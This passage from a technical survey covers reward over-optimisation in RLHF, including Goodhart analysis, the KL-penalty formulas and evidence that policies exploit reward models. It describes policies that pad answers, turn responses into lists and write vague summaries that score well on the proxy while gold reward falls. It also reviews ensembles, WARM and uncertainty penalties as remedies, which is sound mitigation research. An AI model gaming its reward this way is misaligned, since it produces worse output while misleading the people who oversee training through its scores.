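If the error's variance is half that of the gold reward, the fraction is 2/3. Responses with a proxy score 3 points above average are really 2 points better, and those 6 points above are 4 points better. The shortfall doubles from 1 point to 2, but so does the real improvement. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. Small, bounded errors give nearly the same result.

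Best-of-n and the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective both choose among responses to a prompt by proxy score alone. If average gold reward rises with the score, stronger optimisation by either method can only raise gold reward. Gold reward can fall under these methods only if, in some range of scores, higher-scoring responses are worse on average. Independent errors with heavy tails can produce such a range. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful.

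Because their gold curves fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that something other than light-tailed noise was involved. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall and of the coefficient β in their laws. They linked regressional Goodhart to α, the part of the shortfall present from the start. If they are right, retraining on fresh labels can recover the losses in the β term but not those in the α term. However, this is an interpretation of two fitted coefficients, and the experiment did not vary the kind of error or measure how much each kind contributed.

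### How a weaker penalty magnifies a rare error

A small example shows how an error too rare to notice before training can dominate afterwards. Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of response to a prompt:

| Kind of response | Reference probability | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.090 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad but overrated | 0.001 | −2 | 3 |

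The reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of responses. Only about two in every 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy would include an overrated response, so a validation set would hardly register the problem. The closed-form solution gives the policy that is optimal at each penalty weight λ:

| | Before training | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an overrated response | 0.1% | 1.7% | 20% | 97% |
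| Expected proxy reward | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 2.93 |
| Expected gold reward | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −1.90 |
| Expected gold reward if trained on gold reward | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

As the penalty weakens, proxy reward keeps rising, while gold reward peaks at about 0.18 near λ = 0.83 and then collapses. At first, the policy mostly shifts probability from mediocre responses to good ones. But the exponential weight on the response with a score of 3 eventually grows large enough to outweigh that response's tiny starting probability.

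Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a general formula for the loss. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a weight, exp(r̃/λ) divided by its average. These weights average 1, so the change in expected gold reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between gold reward and the weights. Subtracting this change from the one that training on the gold reward would produce gives

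$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\tilde r}}[r^*] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r^*,\; \frac{e^{r^*/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r^*/\lambda}]}\left(1-\frac{e^{\delta/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[e^{\delta/\lambda}]}\right)\right)$$

where π_{r*} is the policy trained on gold reward and π_{r̃} the one trained on the proxy. If δ is the same for every response, the large bracket is zero and nothing is lost. Otherwise the error enters through exp(δ/λ), and halving λ squares that factor. In the example, δ is 5 for the overrated response, so the factor is 148 at λ = 1, about 22,000 at λ = 0.5 and 485 million at λ = 0.25.

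The relative weight of an overrated response grows exponentially. The paper describes the loss itself as growing exponentially too, but this cannot continue indefinitely. In the example, the loss grows from 0.04 to 0.49 to 2.75 and can never exceed 3, the difference between the best and worst gold rewards.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived this result without testing it on an imperfect reward model. The result also applies to a policy at the exact optimum, and in their experiments on summarisation and safety, PPO and DPO earned much less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to the optimum, but it can respond very differently from the optimal policy to a single large error, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. In the example, best-of-n behaves the same whether the overrated response scores 3 or 300. Its expected gold reward reaches 0.86 at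 around n = 37, where fewer than 4% of sets of n responses include an overrated one. At n = 1,000, 63% of sets include one, and expected gold reward is −0.90.

### When a decline is inevitable

Khalaf and colleagues' result that true reward rises and then falls depends on certain conditions. They nevertheless call this pattern "an inevitable property" of best-of-n and some related methods, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite them as having proved that true reward inevitably declines.

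Let u be a response's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest of the reference policy's responses to 1 for the highest, and let g(u) be the average gold reward at that rank. Best-of-n picks rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so integration by parts gives its expected gold reward as

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du \;=\; g(1)-\int_0^1 g'(u)\,u^n\,du \;\approx\; g(1)-\frac{g'(1)}{n+1}$$

where the approximation holds for large n. If gold reward falls as proxy score rises among the top-ranked responses, g′(1) is negative. Expected gold reward is then above g(1) and sinks towards it as n grows, so a decline must come eventually. If g rises all the way to the top, more samples never hurt. Besides these two cases, Khalaf and colleagues describe policies that get worse from the start and policies that get worse before they improve.

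Their claim that the curve has at most one peak or trough for any bounded gold reward is too broad. Suppose the gold reward g is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and between 0.999 and 0.9999, and 0 elsewhere. Expected gold reward is then 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50, 0.69 at n = 3,000 and almost zero at n = 100,000. However, the curve cannot change direction more often than g does. A developer who sees gold reward start to fall therefore needs to know something about g to be sure that the best n has passed.

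Checking the condition for decline requires gold scores for the highest-ranked responses, which are the rarest. Khalaf and colleagues built the condition into one experiment by taking 60,000 responses to a single prompt and making proxy and gold reward move in opposite directions among the top scorers. In another, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some of these models, gold reward also rose and then fell, even though the condition had not been built in.

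### How much of the reward comes from length

Length is easy to measure, so it is a good test of the claim that policies exploit spurious features. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. From Stack, they used 100,000 pairs of technical answers posted on Stack Exchange, where upvotes determine the preferred answer. From RLCD, they used 40,000 pairs of conversational responses that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, such as a request to be unhelpful.

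To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, they sorted responses from before and after PPO by length into 20-token buckets. They calculated how much the average reward rose within each bucket, then averaged these gains, weighting each bucket by its number of responses. This average estimates how much reward would have risen if lengths had stayed the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
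|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The estimate that only 2% came from anything else is uncertain, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Tripling the KL penalty weight to 0.12 made the lengths overlap more. The reward then improved much less, and length still accounted for about 85% of the gain. The Stack model's answers were already close to the length limit, so it had less room to lengthen them.

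The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Judges simulated with OpenAI's language models preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

Even if the judges favoured longer answers, that would not fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the win rates were 48%, 57% and 52%, although on WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy. Training for length must have changed the answers in other ways too. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so encouraged more descriptive text.

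The preference data favoured length only mildly. The longer response won 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues tracked reward models through training and found that the models' predictions on most comparisons had low confidence. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. Balancing the RLCD data by length lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance in the data was not the only cause.

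These results don't show that quality declined, because a longer answer can be a better one. Singhal and colleagues had stopped training after at most 400 steps. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested what happens when training continues. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for the number of words it wrote, with no target length, and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. The gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 PPO steps and then fell steadily, while the proxy reward kept rising.

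Adding a penalty for repetition to the proxy made the fall much smaller, and multiplying it by a measure of relevance to the question prevented the steep drop. The cause of over-optimisation is known in this case because the researchers wrote the proxy and could add the features it lacked, whereas they would have to infer which features a learned reward model relies on.

### Evidence for distribution shift

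Distribution shift is harder to isolate than length. Ackermann and colleagues measured it directly in a toy problem where an action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. As the policy changed, they drew pairs of actions from it and checked whether the reward model ranked them correctly. Accuracy was high at first but fell quickly, and true reward rose and then declined.

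They then tried to correct for the shift without collecting new labels. Their method periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

In the toy problem, this restored accuracy near the current policy, and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum. The method also helped a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time according to a gold reward model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

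The language-model result is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it looks. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy after each round, instead of from the original one. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the way to the full method's 71.7%. Because the weights vary enormously between pairs of long responses, Ackermann and colleagues also raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that the current policy is 1,000 times as likely to write counts for less than 1% more than before. This correction is so small that it can hardly have trained the reward model for a new distribution, and something else may explain part of the remaining gain.

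*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses during PPO also improved true reward. The clearest evidence from language models is still Bai and colleagues' comparison using equal amounts of data, in which training the reward model partly on optimised responses worked better.

Distribution shift can occur even when the reference policy could have written every response. In best-of-n, every candidate comes from the reference policy, and gold reward still falls when n is large enough. The reward model fails in these cases on responses that are too rare for its training data to cover well.

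## Combining several reward models

Because of underspecification, a policy that exploits the errors of one reward model may gain nothing from another trained on the same data. An ensemble makes use of this by combining the scores of several reward models into one and training the policy on the combined score. The method can only work if the models make different mistakes.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

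For k reward models r₁ to r_k, the usual rules are the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a penalty on the variance:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad\quad r_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i \qquad\quad r_{\text{var}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \gamma\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i - r_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

The weight γ sets how much disagreement costs. In this invented example, five reward models score three answers to the same question, and γ is 0.5:

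| Answer | Gold reward | The five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Padded into a list | 0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

Only the fifth model overrates the off-topic answer, but its error is large enough to raise that answer's mean score above the correct answer's. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the off-topic answer last. All five models give the padded list similar scores that are too high. Every rule therefore ranks it first, since even its lowest score is high and there is almost no variance to penalise.

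The variance penalty also fails to offset small errors by a single model. If five models agree and one of them then overrates a response by e, the mean rises by 0.2e and the variance by 0.16e². With γ = 0.5, the combined score still rises for any e below 2.5. With the same γ, subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance prevents this, because the standard deviation rises by 0.4e, twice as much as the mean. Taking the minimum score is similar to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, since the minimum of five scores drawn from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

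The arbitrary zero point of each reward model also matters when scores are combined. Differences in zero point are harmless when the ensemble takes the mean, because they average out to a single shift for each prompt. But if the ensemble takes the minimum and one model scores every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that model's score and the other models have no effect. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty to reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

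### Five models and noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was the first study of ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in language models. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the gold model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. To imitate disagreement between human labellers, they also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped.

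The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seed, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed any over-optimisation, with or without label noise. The mean avoided it with clean labels but not with noisy ones. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold reward was above the single-model average by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The single models' gold reward had already fallen from its peak by then, so a user who stopped at the peak would gain less from switching to an ensemble.

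Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, at which the policy improved much less. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a heavier penalty acts like early stopping. The heavy penalty prevented over-optimisation by keeping the single-model policy near its starting point, while the ensemble allowed the policy to move further before the ensemble's score became misleading.

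Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving towards responses that some members overrated, as the theory predicts.

Ensembles of four and five reward models usually performed about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three. The conservative rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

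### How much reward models disagree

The reward models that Coste and colleagues combined all started from one pretrained model, so they could have inherited the same weaknesses. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models, a Google language model design, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of web text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

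They did this for three tasks. Summarising Reddit posts used human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, and helpful dialogue used human comparisons from Bai and colleagues. In the third task, the reward model checked whether a news article supported a summary.

The results are a direct measurement of underspecification. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. By the usual test they were interchangeable. But when each one picked its favourite among 64 summaries, the picks often differed, and the other models did not rate the winners as highly:

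| 3-billion-parameter models, Reddit summaries | The model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of a random summary | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average score of the chosen summary out of 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| How often they would choose the same summary | – | 43% | 26% |

Reward models with the same pretraining as the one used to choose responses showed 89% of its measured gain, while those with different pretraining showed 76%. Shared pretraining therefore hid more than half of the disagreement. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, a related workshop paper by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, reports that even best-of-n promotes responses on which reward models are more likely to disagree. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, especially under a weak KL penalty.

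This also affects how researchers measure over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two reward models in Bai and colleagues' split-data test came from base models pretrained on the same data, so the test may have understated the problem.

### Does more diversity help?

Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a pretraining ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. A larger T5 reward model compared the best of 64 summaries with an ordinary summary from the reference policy. With the mean rule, the chosen summary won this often:

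| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, and varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed at every model size. The rule for combining rewards made little difference. At the largest size, pretraining ensembles won 90.0% of comparisons using the mean reward and 88.3% using the minimum. Conservative rules such as the minimum did slightly better only with smaller reward models.

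An ensemble is not clearly a better use of memory than a single larger pretrained model, where one is available. In the same results, five 770-million-parameter models, with 3.85 billion parameters in total, did no better than one 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% against 85.3%). Five 220-million-parameter models did much worse than one 770-million-parameter model. On the dialogue task, however, the five 770-million-parameter models beat the single 3-billion-parameter model by 79.2% to 77.9%. Coste and colleagues argue for ensembles because a larger model may not be available, whereas fine-tuning extra copies of an existing one takes little compute. That argument applies only to fine-tuning ensembles, since a pretraining ensemble requires five pretraining runs.

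Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. This table gives the larger T5 model's average score for summaries after training with the mean rule, at KL weights of 0.03 and 0.01. If the score falls as the KL penalty weakens, the policy has over-optimised.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
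| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, all three arrangements over-optimised. At the middle size, only the pretraining ensemble kept improving, while at the largest size all three did.

However, the larger T5 model was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models it was judging, so it could share their mistakes. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on those comparisons, to compare summaries and dialogue responses directly. It was expensive to run, so they used it only for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. Ensembles again did better than single models, but PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the reference policy. A judge trained on the same preference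 data as the reward models can therefore miss over-optimisation.

### Errors that every member shares

To find out what the ensembles failed to catch, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the reference policy's responses and the preference data. They found five such differences, and a pretraining ensemble prevented none of them.

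In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Labellers had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly amplified both tendencies. On the news task, where the reward model checked for factual support, summaries became shorter and vaguer, with fewer numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong. Ensembles helped little on that task, perhaps because every member rewarded the same simple strategy.

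These measurements do not prove that each change made responses worse, since some questions are best answered with a list. But nothing in the preference data explains why the share of lists rose sixfold. The mean was also the only method of combining scores that the researchers measured this way. Policies trained on three of the five reward models individually reached a similar share of lists, so the five models may not all have favoured lists, and using the minimum score could have given a different result.

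Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a general reason for these failures. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change how a reward model rates them. Far from the training data, the reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Because they agree, the estimated uncertainty is low, and optimisation pushes the policy towards those responses.

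### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models. They reached different conclusions about whether ensembles can eliminate over-optimisation, probably in large part because of how the training data was labelled. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model labels the training data and also scores the result. If it gives long answers higher scores, long answers are better by definition. The remaining errors come from smaller models imitating the gold model imperfectly and from randomly flipped labels. Human comparisons also reflect the labellers' own habits, such as a mild preference for length. Every member of the ensemble learns these habits, and an outside judge can count the result as an error.

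The source of diversity explains less of the disagreement between the two studies than it might seem to. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, the weaker option in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, yet reported better results. Pretraining ensembles matter to the disagreement mainly because they revealed how many errors fine-tuning ensembles still shared.

The studies also trained their policies for different lengths of time. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps and plotted gold reward during training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight for 20,000 steps, until it had roughly converged. They argue that a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest proxy reward available at its KL divergence. It has also had less time to find errors that the ensemble members share. The step counts are not directly comparable,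 because the models and batch sizes differed. In best-of-n, Coste and colleagues went further, using up to 12,500 samples, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64.

Neither study compared human and synthetic labels, or short and long runs, with everything else held fixed, so we don't know how much each difference contributed. But the results are compatible, because most of the errors in Coste and colleagues' experiment vary from one training run to the next, and these are the errors an ensemble can remove.

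### What an average converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues turned this distinction into a theorem. They treat each ensemble member as an independent draw from all the reward models that a training procedure could produce. Let r̄ be the average of that whole population and R_k the mean of k members. If all scores are bounded, then as k grows

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{R_k}}[r^*] \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\bar r}}[r^*], \qquad \text{with an expected gap of order } \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

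where π_{R_k} and π_{r̄} are the policies that maximise the KL-penalised objective for those two rewards. If r̄ equals the gold reward, a large enough ensemble does as well as training on the gold reward itself. If r̄ is biased, the ensemble converges to the policy that is optimal for the biased reward.

The proof has two steps. First, two reward functions that give similar scores to the reference policy's responses have optimal policies with similar gold reward. Second, the difference between the mean of k independent draws and the population average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Quadrupling the ensemble from 5 to 20 members therefore halves the bound on the gap.

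To connect the theorem with the experiments, write each member's score as

$$r_i = r^* + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where b is the error common to the whole population and ε_i is the member's own. Averaging shrinks ε_i and leaves b untouched. In a fine-tuning ensemble, every member inherits the quirks of the same pretrained model, so these quirks belong to b. Varying the pretraining seed moves some of them into ε_i, where averaging can reduce them. This is a natural explanation for the rise from 87.3% to 90.0% on Reddit summaries. Habits that come from the human comparisons stay in b however many models are trained.

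The theorem's guarantee is weak for small ensembles because its bound includes a factor that can reach exp(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest absolute score. With m = 3 and λ = 0.25, this is about 100 billion. The factor is so large because the bound is exponentially sensitive to errors, as is Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula for the loss from a proxy. The result also covers only the mean, and the researchers did not run experiments on ensembles.

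### Averaging parameters instead of scores

An ensemble has to run every member on every response during training. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured the cost with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models and found that four of them took four times as long as one. Several cheaper designs exist, and most of them save money by letting the members share more:

| Design | What differs between members | What has to run for each response |
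|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ensemble | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Every model |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | Fine-tuning only | Every model |
| Averaged parameters | Fine-tuning only, merged before use | One model |
| Merged mixture of experts | Some layers within one training run, merged before use | One model |
| Low-rank ensemble | Small updates to one frozen model | That model with each update |
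| Several output heads | The last layer | One model |
| Single-model uncertainty | Nothing | One model and a short calculation |

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their parameters, so that only one network has to be run. Averaging works because fine-tuning from the same pretrained model keeps the networks' parameters close enough together. It would not work for networks trained from scratch, whose parameters end up in incompatible arrangements. When the researchers averaged two of the fine-tuned models, the result was at least as accurate as the two were on average, and usually more so.

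Because the reward models had to start from the same pretrained model, Ramé and colleagues could not use pretraining ensembles, the most effective kind in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. To make the models differ, they instead varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network randomly switched off during training), and started the runs from different checkpoints of the supervised model.

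Averaging the parameters of reward models is more robust to noisy labels than averaging their scores. Ramé and colleagues explain why with a simplified two-layer model. If a fraction p of training runs learn to use a feature, averaging the scores gives that feature weight p. Averaging the parameters gives it weight p², because each of the two layers contributes a factor of p. A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a weight of 0.81, but one that 10% of runs learn drops to 0.01. Features that help a model memorise wrong labels tend to differ from run to run, so averaging the parameters mostly removes them.

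An experiment with 25% of labels flipped was consistent with this account. Averaging parameters reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging scores did, and ranked summaries from new policies more accurately. But while averaging parameters removes the idiosyncrasies of individual runs, it keeps the errors they share. If every run learns a preference for length, then p and p² are both 1, so the preference remains after averaging.

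Ramé and colleagues then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. The policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the same large language model that had labelled the training data, so this test could not reveal faults in the labels. Quality, as scored by a separate reward model, still collapsed in long runs. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise peak quality, possibly because the four additional models were less accurate. WARM with two models also beat an ordinary ensemble of two. The researchers did not try larger ordinary ensembles because of the computation required, so the comparison between pairs is the fairest.

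Fu and Xue's method gets its ensemble members from a single training run. It uses a mixture of experts, which replaces a layer with several parallel copies, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Fu and Xue made eight copies of the feed-forward layers of a supervised model. One expert was always active, with a weight of 0.75, and the router divided the remaining 0.25 among a few of the other seven. After training the model on preference pairs, they merged the eight copies into one by a weighted average. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four for an ensemble of four. The merged model ran as fast as an ordinary one.

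In PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the version with six active routed experts generally earned more gold reward than four-model ensembles under any of the three combination rules, and more than WARM with three models. Gold reward still fell after its peak. The differences in the final responses were small. With a language model as judge, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The version with four active experts won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

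Two features of the experiment weaken the result. The gold model had trained on the same preference data as the proxies, which Eisenstein and colleagues found can hide reward hacking. The ordinary reward model was also a poor baseline, since it picked the preferred response in only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, worse than guessing. The experts have little room to differ. They start out identical, share all the other layers and learn in a single run, and the seven routed experts together contribute only a quarter of the merged layer.

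### Sharing most of the network

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing its original parameters and learning a small update to each of the chosen parameter matrices, as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. These updates often have less than 1% as many parameters as the model, so several reward models can share one frozen network, with only the updates stored separately for each.

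Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that an ordinary ensemble of this kind estimated uncertainty poorly, and suspected that its members were too similar. To make the members differ, they stacked all the members' A matrices and added a training term that favours a large nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, and it approximates the matrix's rank. If every member learns the same directions, the stack has no higher rank than a single member's matrix, and the rank rises as the members learn different ones.

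During reinforcement learning, Zhai and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores, measured relative to its running average. They report that this reduced over-optimisation and raised gold reward in summarisation and question answering. However, members with diverse parameters can still make the same errors. For example, two members can use different directions inside the network and still both reward responses for containing lists.

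*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that uses even fewer computing resources, in which one network has several output layers, or heads, that each produce a score. In the experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three heads led to about as much gold reward as an ensemble of three complete models, and both did better than a single model. The three-headed model needed one pass over the preference data, while each member of the full ensemble needed three.

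The heads receive the same features from a shared network, so they can differ only in how they weigh them. It is therefore surprising that so little was lost by using them instead of complete models. One possible reason is that the complete models were not very diverse either. The experiment used a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and did not test whether the heads shared the hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues had found.

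### Estimating uncertainty from one model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, dispensed with the ensemble altogether. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features, the embedding e(x, y), by a list of learned weights. The researchers assume that the features are reliable and that only the weights are uncertain. The uncertainty of a score then depends on how well the training data cover the direction in which its embedding points:

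$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M^{-1}\, e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \kappa I + \sum_{\text{training responses}} e\,e^{\top}$$

Here κ is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b sets the width of the confidence interval. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and κ = 1. If the training data contain 10,000 responses that point in one direction and a single response at right angles to them, U is 0.01b for a new response in the first direction and 0.71b for one in the second. M needs to be computed only once, so scoring a response takes little more computation than before.

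This estimate grows with distance from the training data, unlike the disagreement within an ensemble. When Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies against a proxy of the same size, the estimate rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less closely, and on Reddit summaries it did not rise steadily as the gap grew. Using five such models did not help. The smaller models kept total compute comparable, but they also put the ensemble at a disadvantage because each was a weaker reward model.

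Their training method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the worst weights within the confidence region. If g is the difference between the average embedding of the policy's responses and that of a set of reference responses, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[r] - b\sqrt{g^{\top} M^{-1} g} - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

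The reference responses can be human-written or any others of acceptable quality. Penalising each response separately would mean assuming the worst possible weights for every response, even though no single set of weights could be worst for all of them. AdvPO assumes one set of weights for the whole distribution, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this makes it less pessimistic.

GPT-4 and human labellers preferred AdvPO's Reddit summaries to those of ordinary PPO by 75% to 18%, and to those of a policy trained with the three-model ensemble by 77% to 20%. The margins were smaller on dialogue, at 31% to 20% against PPO and 43% to 30.5% against the ensemble. AdvPO also clearly beat an ensemble of five low-rank reward models on both tasks.

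Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries comes from the reference responses, which were high quality for that task. Its lead over PPO shrank from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO used the same reference responses without any estimate of uncertainty. AdvPO without reference responses lost to the full version 74% to 17%. On dialogue, where the reference responses varied in quality, AdvPO's lead over PPO was about the same whether or not PPO used them.

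AdvPO relies on the features of one network, so it lacks the diversity of an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues object that methods of this kind account for uncertainty from the limited number of preference pairs but not for uncertainty in the pretrained features. AdvPO's uncertainty estimate also measures how familiar a response is, not whether its score is right. If the training data contain many long answers and labellers tended to prefer them, a padded answer can have low uncertainty and too high a score.

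## Training reward models to ignore irrelevant features

Combining several reward models cannot remove an error that all of them learned from the same preference data, such as overrating long answers. Other remedies train a single reward model so that features unrelated to quality have less influence on its score. Some target one feature that the developer names in advance, while others target features that nobody has identified.

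### The information bottleneck

A reward model calculates its score from a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Much of that information has no bearing on which response people prefer, but the reward model can learn to use any of it that happens to fit the training labels. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an information bottleneck, which compresses the hidden state into a short, noisy code, and calculates the score from that code alone.

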